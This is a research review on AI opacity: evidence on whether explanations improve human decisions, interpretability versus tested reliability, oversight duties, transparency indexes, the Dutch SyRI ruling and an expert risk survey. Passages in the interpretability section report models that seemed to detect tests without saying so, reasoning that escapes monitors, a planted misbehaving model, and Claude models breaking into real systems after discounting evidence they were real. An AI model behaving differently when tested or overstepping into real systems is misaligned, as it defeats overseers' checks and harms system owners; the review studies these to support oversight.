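Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 experiments on explainable AI (XAI) in which people sorted cases into categories. In the relevant comparison, all 7,706 participants saw an AI's prediction and some also saw an explanation. The explanations improved accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with explanations would do better about 53 times in 100.

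Even this may be an overestimate. In the experiments with a low risk of bias, the effect was only 0.05 standard deviations, which could easily be chance, while in those with a high risk it was 0.28. People given predictions and explanations outperformed people with no AI by 0.52 standard deviations, so most of the benefit seems to come from the predictions.

The type of explanation made no clear difference. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), an experiment on loan approvals, showed each group of participants one of four common types: the three most similar applicants, how much each fact about the applicant had counted, a rule behind the prediction, or three altered versions of the application that would have changed the result. In Haag's pooled data, showing how much each fact counted had a small effect (0.11), and neither similar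 cases (0.07) nor altered applications (−0.02) had a significant effect.

The altered application is close to what the EU Court of Justice suggested giving people who want to contest a decision. Haag's result doesn't count against that use because an applicant, unlike a participant in an experiment, can check the facts about herself.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, report a more favourable result. They had AI agents find and read experiments on generative AI, which yielded 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People working with an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.53 standard deviations, and the gain was larger in experiments where the AI gave an explanation. But this compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had better models or easier tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory and say it doesn't establish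 a cause. Haag's comparison is better evidence on this point because it was made within experiments.

*AutoAnalysis* also shows how much misplaced trust might worsen results. In the 171 comparisons that included the AI working alone, people with an AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the better of the two would have done alone. The same team's 2024 meta-analysis of 370 effect sizes, mostly from older kinds of AI, found a shortfall of 0.23, and explanations made no significant difference. When the AI is the better of the two, a shortfall means that people are making some of its answers worse. They might do so because they can't see how it works, but also out of inattention or overconfidence.

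A re-analysis of the 2024 data, *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), suggests that explanations work better when people can learn how useful they are. Explanations were associated with better results than either the human or the AI achieved alone when participants found out afterwards whether they had been right, and with worse results when they did not. Explanations may therefore help the loan officer less, because the officer never finds out which refused applicants would have repaid.

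Some single trials have found clear benefits from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, from 2025, 76 dermatologists diagnosed skin lesions with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to recognising melanomas and harmless lesions, was 79.9% with predictions alone and 82.7% with explanations. With explanations, 34 of the dermatologists did better and 20 did worse. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, report a much larger effect in a manufacturing task. Heatmaps showing which part of an image the AI had relied on cut experts' median error rate to a fifth of what it was with an unexplained AI.

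Both tasks are visual, which may matter. If a heatmap marks a spot on a product, a worker can check that spot for a defect herself. A loan officer who learns that income counted heavily against an applicant has nothing comparable to check. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), which studied the effects of predictions and their explanations separately, also concludes that the right kind of support depends on the task.

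Two experiments from 2026 tested whether explanations help people recognise wrong advice, and neither found that they do. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* measured how often people followed an AI when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. Written explanations improved this score by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it broke the advice down by type of input. But their effect on how often people followed the AI didn't differ detectably between right and wrong advice, and if an AI is usually right, people can raise their score just by following it more. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, explanations written by a language model hardly changed people's accuracy, but made them rely on predictions more, and much of that increase was on wrong predictions.

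Clinicians had shown the same weakness in a 2023 study by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, which gave 457 of them descriptions of patients in hospital with acute respiratory failure and asked about three possible causes. Unaided, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Seeing a sound model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when the predictions came with heatmaps meant to show which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model. The researchers also built biased models, including one that diagnosed pneumonia in every patient aged 80 or over. These lowered accuracy by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 points with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The biased models' heatmaps often highlighted parts of the X-ray that were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but most clinicians didn't realize from this that the models were biased.

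Counting successful studies can overstate the benefits of explainable AI. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, 23 of the 34 studies that measured clinicians' decisions reported an improvement, but only eight studies in the review had a low risk of bias. In one of the successes, 35 neurosurgeons were 82.5% accurate unaided, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and explanations, so most of the gain came from the predictions. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) had warned about this problem after finding that predictions helped people and explanations added no significant further benefit.

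### Why a null result doesn't clear opacity

The small benefit of explanations in these experiments is weak evidence that opacity does little damage through misplaced trust, because most of the experiments never removed the opacity. Haag notes that they mainly used post-hoc explanations, which a separate procedure produces for an already trained model without changing it. As Babic and colleagues said of LIME, such a procedure may describe a simpler model that happens to agree with the original. Participants who receive explanations then still have an opaque system, along with a description of it that may be false.

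Positive results need the same caution. A persuasive explanation makes people follow an AI's advice more often, which improves their results whenever the AI is better at the task than they are, even if they haven't understood anything.

A fair test would need to improve people's understanding of a model, confirm the improvement, and then measure whether they made better decisions. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, came close to this. In its experiments, 3,800 participants estimated apartment prices with help from a model. Some saw only the model's estimates, and others also saw its formula. People who saw a short formula were better at predicting the model's estimates, so they understood it better. But they were no better at knowing when to follow it, and people who saw the formula were worse at correcting the model's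 large mistakes, perhaps because they had too many figures to look at.

This result is stronger evidence against the trust mechanism than any null result for post-hoc explanations. It is much less relevant to the other three mechanisms, because the participants were members of the public making quick estimates online. An auditor with a month to search the same formula for a fault is in a very different position, as is an applicant who needs to know only one fact about one decision.

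### Interpretable models or tested reliability?

In her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin argues that organisations should use models that people can read instead of adding explanations to opaque ones. If an explanation always matched the model, nobody would need the model, so a separate explanation must be wrong in some cases. If it is right 90% of the time, the user can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong. Rudin also argues that opacity often brings no gain in accuracy, because simple models usually predict about as well as complicated ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as income or past convictions. Her example is a rule of a few lines that predicts rearrest from a defendant's age, sex and number of previous offences about as accurately as COMPAS.

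Alex John London reached nearly the opposite conclusion about medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, also from 2019. Like Babic and colleagues, he notes that people have relied on drugs that no one fully understood. He adds that plausible theories about the body have led doctors to give useless or harmful treatments. In his view, patients are safer with evidence that a system is accurate at a specific task than with an account of its reasoning.

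In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?* (2021), Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma describe what such evidence might be: checks that the software works and its results match reality, tests of whether those results hold up when conditions change, a record of past successes and failures, and expert judgement. They add that a reliable result doesn't tell a doctor what she ought to do for a particular patient. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a 2025 study of clinicians, quotes a similar proposal for "rigorous internal and external validation" as a more direct way to get what people want from explanations.

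Much of this dispute depends on whether a test would reveal the fault. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described an older project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A readable model in the project had learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. Patients with asthma did die less often in the data, because hospitals had given them more intensive care. Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals would have confirmed the pattern, yet sending asthmatics home could have killed some of them. A neural network predicted deaths more accurately, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients because it had presumably learned the same pattern and they couldn't see what else it had learned.

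London could answer that this was the wrong test, since he wants evidence about a system's intended use. A trial that sent home patients rated low-risk would have exposed the problem, but it would have endangered people with asthma. Any doctor who read the rule could have rejected it at once.

The lender has a similar problem. Its model could have an excellent record on the loans it approved while wrongly refusing 200 people a year, because the record leaves those people out. To estimate how many refusals were wrong, the lender would have to make loans to a random sample of the applicants its model rejected and see who repaid. It could afford to do that on a small scale and get a good estimate, but it still wouldn't know which of the other rejected applicants it should have approved.

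Rudin's argument is therefore strong for lending, where the data suit simple models and the worst mistakes are invisible. London's is stronger for cases such as a scan that a biopsy will later check, because the hospital soon learns when the model is wrong and can test it on the kinds of patients it treats. Even a readable model needs testing, because people who can read a model still overlook its mistakes, as the apartment experiments showed.

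### Finding faults in frontier models

Nobody can replace a frontier language model with a few lines of rules, so developers who want to understand one have to study the model itself. There is now some evidence that doing so helps them find faults.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that Anthropic used to check its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release. A model's internal state as it works is a long list of numbers, called activations. The tool uses two other models. One turns the numbers into a written description, and the other tries to recover the numbers from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the recovered numbers are close to the originals, so the description has to carry information about them.

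An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. Descriptions of the model's workings suggested that it was persistently treating the user as a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language. Developers were able to trace the error to its source with the help of these descriptions, which is the reverse of the first mechanism, though they might have found the bad data some other way.

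Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran a comparison close to the one needed to test the undetected-errors mechanism. They had AI agents investigate a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with the tool were better at finding the root cause than agents with other methods, and could succeed without seeing the data that had caused the problem. This is probably the best evidence here that opacity lets faults survive, but the researchers were testing their own method on a planted fault, and accidental faults may be harder to find.

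OpenAI's researchers looked for faults differently, using 35 pairs of good and bad answers that a misaligned model had given to the same prompts. They picked out the 100 internal features whose contribution differed most between the good and bad answers. Many of these features were related to misbehaviour, including ones labelled "fraudulent" and "hacker". A feature can accompany bad answers without causing them, so the researchers tested the causal link separately.

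These tools are also relevant to whether testers can predict what a model will do. Anthropic's tool found cases where Claude seemed to believe it was being tested but didn't say so. Such a model may act differently in ordinary use, as Rost warned. No one can confirm what a model believes, but the readings showed suspicion more often in tests than in real conversations, and less often when the researchers made the tests more realistic, as one would expect if they were accurate.

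The descriptions can get details wrong. For instance, given a text about a royal dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for recurring themes and confirm them by other methods. Finding nothing is even harder to interpret. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic that such methods can demonstrate misalignment, but thinks that "failure to do so tells us little" (quoted in Henry 2026, *Whatever the Odds*).

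Two leading interpretability teams have lowered their ambitions. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely and towards problems it could make measurable progress on. Anthropic's team made a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

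One of Lindsey's reasons is that other ways of monitoring models may be getting worse. Developers can read what a model writes as it reasons, but newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at reasoning this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the AI Security Institute, the British government's AI testing body, warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade and that the limits of many are poorly understood.

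Recent incidents show how opacity can contribute to a harm without starting it. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude models had broken into real systems during four cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet, and they discounted evidence that their targets were real. Understanding the models better wouldn't have corrected the configuration, but a monitor that could read their internal states might have caught them discounting the evidence in time for someone to step in. Anthropic already runs monitors of this kind, but Lindsey thinks they aren't yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

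## When is opacity a failure of oversight?

AI systems are often opaque because of decisions people made. Those people may have failed to keep records, turned away an auditor, withheld information, or deployed a system knowing that nobody could test it properly. On this view, if nobody can check a system, we should find out who could have prevented that.

The lender's engineers might train the model without recording which past loans they used, so that nobody can later work out why it gives self-employed applicants lower scores. Its lawyers might refuse to give an outside auditor access. Its managers might tell staff not to send applicants reasons, and its board might approve a neural network after analysts had warned that they couldn't interpret it. The applicant gets the same unexplained letter in each case, but a different group at the lender could have acted otherwise.

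A decision that makes an AI system opaque is an oversight failure only if it breached a duty. For example, a lender may be foolish to discard its training records, but doing so is not an oversight failure if it had no obligation to keep them.

### What an overseer needs

Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems but doesn't define "effective". In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They propose four conditions, all necessary, for a person to achieve this.

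| Condition | What the overseer must have | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | The ability to change the system or its effects | The loan officer can overturn a refusal |
| Epistemic access | Enough knowledge to tell when to act and how | She can tell which refusals are likely to be wrong |
| Self-control | The ability to choose an action and carry it out | She isn't too tired or bored to pay attention |
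| Fitting intentions | The wish to do the job properly | She wants to catch mistakes and not merely clear her desk |

Each condition is a matter of degree. An overseer needs only enough knowledge for the job, and an admissions tutor may need less power over a system than a factory worker needs over a robot beside her. But the power has to be real. If the stop button doesn't work, or the workplace routinely ignores her objections, the overseer has only what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option.

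Opacity removes epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues list features that help or hinder overseers, and they link a system's understandability only to this condition. A loan officer using an opaque model can still overturn any refusal, but she doesn't know which ones to overturn.

Opacity may also weaken the other conditions indirectly. An overseer who must write a report whenever she overrides the system may let a wrong output stand if she thinks she couldn't justify overriding it. An officer who can't see the model's reasons will often think that. People also tend to be more motivated when they get feedback on their work, and she gets none on the applicants she turns away. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which applies the four conditions to interface design, suggests that more satisfying work could make overseers more likely to have the right intentions.

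However, ending the opacity doesn't by itself produce oversight. If an auditor can read every line of the lender's model but the lender is free to ignore the auditor's advice, the auditor has epistemic access without causal power.

The conditions also affect who is to blame. For Sterz and colleagues, a person is morally responsible for something if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control with respect to it. So if the loan officer has no way of knowing which refusals are wrong, she isn't responsible for missing them. Whoever gave her the job without the means to do it is more likely to be at fault. This matters because a company can appoint a human reviewer mainly to have someone to blame when things go wrong, and critics already worry that human oversight lends legitimacy to flawed systems.

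### Is a missing control a risk?

Risk managers have a maxim that a missing control is not itself a risk. *Communicating Technology Risk to Nontechnical People*, published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and risk managers, calls an item on a company's list of risks "a control deficiency, not an actual risk" if the company could remove it by fixing something. *Control Deficiencies Are NOT Risks*, from the FAIR Institute, which promotes a method for quantifying risk, defines risks as loss events. It warns that organisations that confuse control deficiencies with risks analyse the wrong issues and base large financial decisions on them.

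Suppose the lender's register lists "we do not give applicants reasons". This is a control deficiency, because the lender could delete the item as soon as it started giving reasons. It would have to keep the item "our model refuses creditworthy people, who lose money", because giving reasons would get only half of the wrongful refusals reversed.

ISACA's test works less well for a neural network. If nobody knows how to make the network readable, the item "our model is uninterpretable" stays on the register indefinitely and so looks like a risk. If researchers then invented a tool for reading it, the same item would become a control deficiency, even though the model's effect on applicants hadn't changed. The FAIR Institute's definition avoids this problem because an unreadable model isn't a loss event, whether or not anyone can fix it.

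Gipiškis and colleagues allow weaknesses in risk management measures, and things people fail to do, to count as risk sources. This doesn't contradict the maxim, because a risk source is not itself a risk, and a missing letter can make a loss more likely without being a loss.

The remaining difference is one of purpose. An analyst comparing expected losses has good reason to leave everything else out. Gipiškis and colleagues wrote their catalogue partly as a checklist to make safety engineers less likely to overlook something, and omitting weak controls would make it less useful for that. The vocabulary can still mislead people who use both kinds of document. Gipiškis and colleagues say that their "risk sources" correspond to what the MIT repository calls "risks", so an item can be listed as a risk in the repository even though, under the maxim, it is not a risk and does not belong in a risk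 register.

The maxim also doesn't specify who should have supplied the control. The lender has no second model to check the first, and it doesn't interview every applicant at home. Nobody would call these gaps oversight failures, because nobody was required to fill them. To show that the missing letters are a failure, one has to point to a law, a contract or a professional standard that required someone to send them.

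### How much opacity do companies choose?

The best evidence that companies choose to be opaque comes from an index of what they publish. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots and many other products. Companies could earn one point on each of 100 indicators. Of these, 34 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power; 30 cover the model and its release; and 36 cover how people use it and how the company responds to problems.

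Seven companies wrote their own reports for the index, and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources. Two researchers scored every indicator separately, agreed 89% of the time, and settled their disagreements by discussion. Companies could challenge their scores or disclose more before the results became final, and this raised scores by almost ten points on average.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Highest score |
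|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 |
| 2025 | 13 | 41 | 95 |

Scores in 2025 ranged from 14, for xAI and Midjourney, to 95, for IBM. Companies revealed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. Only four of the 13 companies tested their model's risks before release and published the results at release. None disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it used, so outsiders can't tell how much of a good result comes from the model having already seen the questions.

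The fall from 58 to 41 is hard to interpret because the two editions used different criteria. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, but the same problem applies. Only nine indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made some of the others stricter. The 2024 edition also covered only companies that had agreed to submit reports. Still, disclosure clearly declined in a few cases. AI21 Labs, for instance, disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025, although it had the third-highest score that year.

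The spread of scores is better evidence of companies' choices than the average is. On the 34 indicators about what goes into a model, IBM earned every point, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none. Wan and colleagues accept that the industry has reasons for secrecy. Copyright lawsuits make it risky to describe training data, and companies may regard their computing resources as a competitive advantage. They argue that these pressures can explain why scores are low but not why they differ so much, and conclude that a company's choices are a core factor.

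This is reasonable, though the companies are in different positions. IBM sells to businesses, which may want assurances about training data before they build on a model. The models thought to have used the most computing power come from the developers that disclose least about it. OpenAI may therefore have stronger reasons for secrecy than IBM. Schön and colleagues instead list opacity alongside concentrated power, weak governance and market pressure as conditions that shape the whole industry. Both accounts can be true. Market pressure may explain why so many companies choose secrecy, but no technical obstacle stops a developer from saying how much data it used.

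A low score doesn't establish an oversight failure, because most of the indicators aren't legal duties. Wan and colleagues note that the AI Act requires little public disclosure from these developers, apart from a summary of their training data. When they asked 23 companies to take part, one declined because its team was too busy and another because it didn't consider itself an AI developer. Both chose to stay opaque, perhaps unwisely, but no company was required to take part.

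The index also measures only disclosure, not whether anyone can explain why a model produced a particular output. A company earns a point for releasing its model's weights, which hardly anyone could make sense of. It can sometimes earn one by stating that it lacks a piece of information and naming the supplier that has it. IBM scored 95 because it publishes a great deal about its Granite model, but Granite is still a large neural network, so its outputs are hard to explain. A lender that kept a one-page scorecard secret would do very badly on an index like this, even if the scorecard were easy to understand.

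### The SyRI judgment

A Dutch case shows how a court can treat opacity as a failure when a duty exists. The Dutch government used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*, or "system risk indication") to look for welfare fraud, tax fraud and breaches of labour law. Municipalities, the tax authority and other public bodies could ask the minister for social affairs to combine their records across 17 categories of data, including work, tax, property and housing.

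A risk model gave each case points for suspicious signs, with more points for rarer signs, and flagged cases that scored above a fixed threshold. Analysts at a government inspectorate checked the flagged cases for errors. If a case still looked suspicious, the minister could issue a "risk report" marking the person as worth investigating, and the report stayed on a register for up to two years. The government didn't have to tell the person, who would normally find out only by asking or if an investigation followed.

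Civil-society groups and two individuals sued, and a trade union federation joined them. On 5 February 2020, The Hague District Court (2020) held that the legislation behind SyRI violated Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life, and had no binding effect.

The court agreed with the government that fraud was costly, that fighting it was a legitimate aim and that the need was pressing enough to justify some intrusion into people's lives. But the judges lacked the information to find that SyRI struck a fair balance.

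The government said that SyRI was a simple decision tree and did not learn by itself. But it would not disclose the risk model or its indicators, because citizens could then adjust their behaviour. The judges called this "a deliberate choice" and said they couldn't assess whether the government's description was right or whether the model was biased against people with low incomes or an immigrant background. The concern about bias had some basis, because the government had confirmed that it used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The analysts' check for errors did not satisfy the court, because the way they made the final selection was also secret.

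The court's second ground was that no independent party reviewed each project as a whole beforehand. Each participating body decided for itself whether its own data were necessary. A national steering group gave only non-binding advice, and its members represented organisations with an interest in catching fraud.

In Sterz and colleagues' terms, the steering group lacked causal power, and its members' intentions may not have fitted the role of a neutral reviewer. The court and the people who were the subjects of risk reports lacked epistemic access. The inspectorate's analysts could presumably see the model, so SyRI may not have been opaque to them. The opacity was a failure of outside oversight, and would have been one however well the analysts did their work.

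SyRI is one of the clearest examples of opacity as a failure of oversight. The Hague District Court found that SyRI interfered with private life, and it struck down the SyRI legislation because nobody could verify that the interference was proportionate. The court did not find that SyRI had discriminated against anyone or that any risk report was wrong.

The SyRI case also shows that the duty can come from the Convention, which stands above a country's own statutes. The SyRI legislation didn't require the government to disclose the model, so officials who kept it secret were following the rules. The court faulted the legislation itself, because the Convention gives lawmakers a special responsibility when they adopt a technology like this. In the COMPAS case, by contrast, nobody had a duty to audit the tool.

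The court left open the possibility, however, that further legal safeguards could have made up for the lack of insight into the model. An independent body with full access to SyRI and the power to stop a project might have been enough, even if the public never saw the indicators.

### When nobody can understand the model

The Dutch government could have disclosed its model, but developers of large neural networks often have nothing comparable to disclose. This is the main objection to treating opacity as an oversight failure. The developers don't understand the models either, so they aren't withholding an explanation, and nobody can have a duty to provide one that doesn't exist. If Wood and Rebera are right that nearly all systems trained on large datasets are opaque in principle, this objection applies to most modern AI. Opacity would then be an oversight failure in cases of secret scorecards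 and missing paperwork, but in few others.

The usual reply is that somebody still decided to use the model. Suppose the lender's board reads the analysts' warning and buys the neural network anyway. It could have kept the scorecard, or let the network approve loans while staff decided on every refusal. The board had the power to say no and was free to do so. It also knew that nobody could read the network, and it didn't need to understand the network to know this. It therefore meets all the conditions that Sterz and colleagues set for moral responsibility.

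In the SyRI case, the judges cited similar advice from the Advisory Division of the Council of State, which reviews Dutch legislation. The Division warned that a public body that bases its actions partly on a self-learning system can't properly justify its decisions, because the people using the system don't understand why it finds a link. If so, a body with a duty to give reasons would fail in that duty by adopting such a system, even if it admitted how little it understood.

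The reply shows who is responsible for the decision, but not that they were at fault. A doctor can be right to prescribe a drug that nobody fully understands, and the board might likewise have been right to buy the network if it had strong evidence that the network made fewer mistakes than the scorecard, and if applicants could still get refusals reviewed. To show fault, a critic must also show that the evidence was too weak for what was at stake, or that the lender owed applicants reasons it could no longer give.

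Responsibility also becomes harder to assign when several organisations are involved. A small lender may have to choose between opaque models from suppliers that tell it very little. Under Sterz and colleagues' account, a party that doesn't know about a risk isn't responsible for it, so more of the responsibility would fall on a supplier that knew and said nothing. Several parties can share responsibility for the same risk if each meets the conditions. The definition doesn't cover groups as such, though Sterz and colleagues think it could be adapted. This leaves a gap when a whole industry adopts opaque models because each firm fears falling behind.

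Models that behave differently when they detect a test are an even harder case. A developer that tested such a model carefully, found nothing wrong and released it in good faith wouldn't be responsible for a fault it had no way of discovering. But once developers know that models can do this, they also know that a clean test result is weaker evidence than it looks, and others can criticise a developer that ignores this.

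### What this classification adds and misses

A regulator can't tell from an entry that reads "lack of transparency" who is responsible. If it treats the lender's opacity as an oversight failure, it has to work out whether the engineers discarded the records, the managers stopped the letters or the board bought a network against advice. It can then order those responsible to do something about it. It can also act before anyone has lost money, as the Dutch court did.

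But classifying opacity as a failure of oversight doesn't show how much damage it does. A regulator that never opens the lender's records breaches the same duty whether the model makes no errors or wrongly refuses 200 people a year. The classification also leaves out people whom nobody had a duty to inform, such as an applicant in a country with no right to an explanation, who loses the same €1,000 as one whose lender broke the law.

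Some opacity would remain even if everyone did their duty. The lender could keep complete records, admit every auditor, publish everything it knew about its network and answer each request as fully as it could. Neither its analysts nor the auditors would then be able to say what rule the network had learned.

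## Does mixing causes and harms distort which risks get priority?

Organisations can't work on every risk at once, so they rank them, often starting from a published list. When a list mixes causes with harms, people have to compare a cause such as opacity with harms such as fraud or discrimination on one scale. This may push causes down the ranking, because the harms they lead to are already listed separately.

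Two risk managers at the lender could disagree in this way without disputing any facts. Both know that wrongful refusals cost applicants €200,000 a year and that giving reasons would prevent half of that. Their register has one line for wrongful refusals and another for opacity. The first manager enters nothing for opacity, because the line for wrongful refusals already includes the whole loss. The second enters €100,000, the part of the loss that giving reasons would prevent. If the lender averages the two figures, it gets €50,000, which neither manager believes.

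A list that mixes causes and harms distorts priorities if an item's rank depends more on how the item is classified than on how much harm people think it does. A low rank for opacity wouldn't prove distortion, since opacity may do less harm than most other items on the list.

### How 272 experts rated 24 risks

The most useful evidence is a survey based on the MIT taxonomy. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 AI experts from 37 countries about the taxonomy's 24 subdomains. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see how the others answered and why, and can then change their answers. The survey ran for three rounds from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all three.

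The experts rated only the subdomains they said they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm (negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic) according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments add no new measures aimed at AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks.

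To get a single score, the researchers number the severity levels from 1 to 5 and average them, weighting each by its probability. A web page for the study, MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, gives the example of a risk with a 20% chance of negligible harm, 30% minor, 30% substantial, 15% severe and 5% catastrophic. That risk's mean severity is 0.2 + 0.6 + 0.9 + 0.6 + 0.25 = 2.55.

The table shows the five subdomains with the highest mean severity under business as usual, followed by opacity. A catastrophe means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. The last column classifies each entry by the wording of its definition.

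| Subdomain | Mean severity (1–5) | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | Chance of catastrophe, with mitigations | Kind of item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | Risk factor |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | Risk factor |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | Misuse that leads directly to harm |
| Power centralization | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | Partly a risk factor, partly a harm |
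| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5–10% | Event, with the harms that follow |
| Lack of transparency or interpretability | 3.44 at most | Above 5% | 5–10% | Risk factor |

The results for the whole list put limits on opacity's scores. Opacity was outside the top five, so its mean can't be higher than the fifth-highest score. With mitigations, its chance of catastrophe was between 5% and 10%, since no subdomain fell below 5% and opacity was not among the five that stayed above 10%.

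In a separate question, every expert was asked to choose the three subdomains that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, and the fifth most popular choice got 21.6%. Opacity was again outside the top five, so at most 21.6% chose it. If everyone had picked at random, each subdomain would have got 12.5%.

Saeri and colleagues warn that the probabilities summarise experts' beliefs, not measured frequencies. They also cite research in which specialists gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records did. These limitations matter less for a ranking than whether the experts judged every entry the same way.

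### A risk without its own column

The experts judged severity with a rubric that describes each level in ten columns, one for each area of harm. Four columns cover physical harm to people and damage to infrastructure, property and the environment. The other six cover financial loss, toxic content, discrimination, and damage to rights, democracy and privacy. Because privacy has its own column, an expert can rate a leak of personal data by how many people's data leaked, even if nobody ever misuses it. Opacity has no column, so experts had to work out what it might lead to and rate that. In effect, the rubric treats a loss of privacy as a harm in itself and opacity as a risk factor.

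Two experts applying the rubric to the loan case could give ratings as far apart as 1 and 3. Because the lender doesn't give reasons, €100,000 of losses go uncorrected each year, which is a minor financial loss on the rubric ($10,000 to $1 million). An expert who thinks that withholding reasons seriously violates people's rights would also count the 3,000 refused applicants and choose "substantial", the level for major violations affecting thousands. MIT FutureTech told experts to use the highest level when several types of harm were possible, so this expert would answer 3. An expert who thinks that the losses belong under another entry, and that nobody has a right to reasons, would answer 1. The real experts were rating risks to the whole world rather than one lender, but they also had to choose which harms to count.

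The experts' comments show that they assessed opacity in different ways. One did not believe that a lack of transparency is "a risk with meaningful societal implications in itself", because its effects were "better captured by follow-on risks". This expert still gave it "a low, but nonzero, chance of harm" because it contributes to those risks. Another expert, who chose opacity as a top concern, wrote that a lack of interpretability "makes us extremely vulnerable to a broader range of risks" and prevents people from knowing whether a model is lying to them.

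Both experts seem to think opacity matters because of its consequences. The first leaves most of those consequences to other entries, while the second counts them under opacity. They may disagree less than they appear to, because one was explaining an answer about severity and the other an answer about top concerns. Saeri and colleagues chose comments that reflected patterns among several experts, but don't report how many took each view.

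A third expert said black boxes have already killed people through misdiagnosis and in the Boeing plane crashes. The Boeing example is a poor one for AI, because the 737 MAX crashes involved conventional flight-control software that Boeing had left out of pilots' manuals. But it does show how much a rating depends on what the rater attributes to opacity. The two crashes killed 346 people, which would count as severe under the rubric, so an expert who blamed opacity for them would start from level 4.

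Most experts gave opacity at least a 5% chance of catastrophe even with mitigations. Not understanding a model can't kill a million people by itself, so they may have counted the harms that opacity could lead to. But they had 100 points to divide among five boxes, and may simply have put a few in each. AI welfare, the risk of mistreating AI systems that might be sentient, also got at least 5%, although one expert was more than 99.999% sure that it would come to nothing.

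AI welfare posed a similar problem for the rubric, which has no column for harm to AI systems. The researchers told experts to adapt the column on rights, and many found this difficult. The researchers therefore left AI welfare out of the main figures and warned readers not to conclude from its low ratings that it is unimportant. They gave no such warning about opacity. The difference is partly justified, because opacity can hurt people in ways the rubric does cover, but opacity's score also depends on how each rater adapted the rubric.

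Saeri and colleagues are inconsistent about whether the categories overlap. In a supplement on the study's design, they write that the taxonomy was meant to be "mutually exclusive and collectively exhaustive", so that each risk would fit exactly one category. They considered this important because experts had to rate clearly distinct risks. But in a footnote to the results, they write that two categories overlap in practice and that Slattery and colleagues did not treat the domains as mutually exclusive. The footnote fits the repository's coding rules better. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), the press release for the study, also reports that the researchers think the categories overlap.

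This inconsistency is especially a problem for opacity. An expert who took the 24 entries to be distinct would have had good reason, when rating opacity, to leave out anything that belonged under another entry. Undetected errors could go under lack of robustness, weak enforcement under governance failure, and biased decisions under discrimination, which would leave very little to rate under opacity.

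### Some causes score very high

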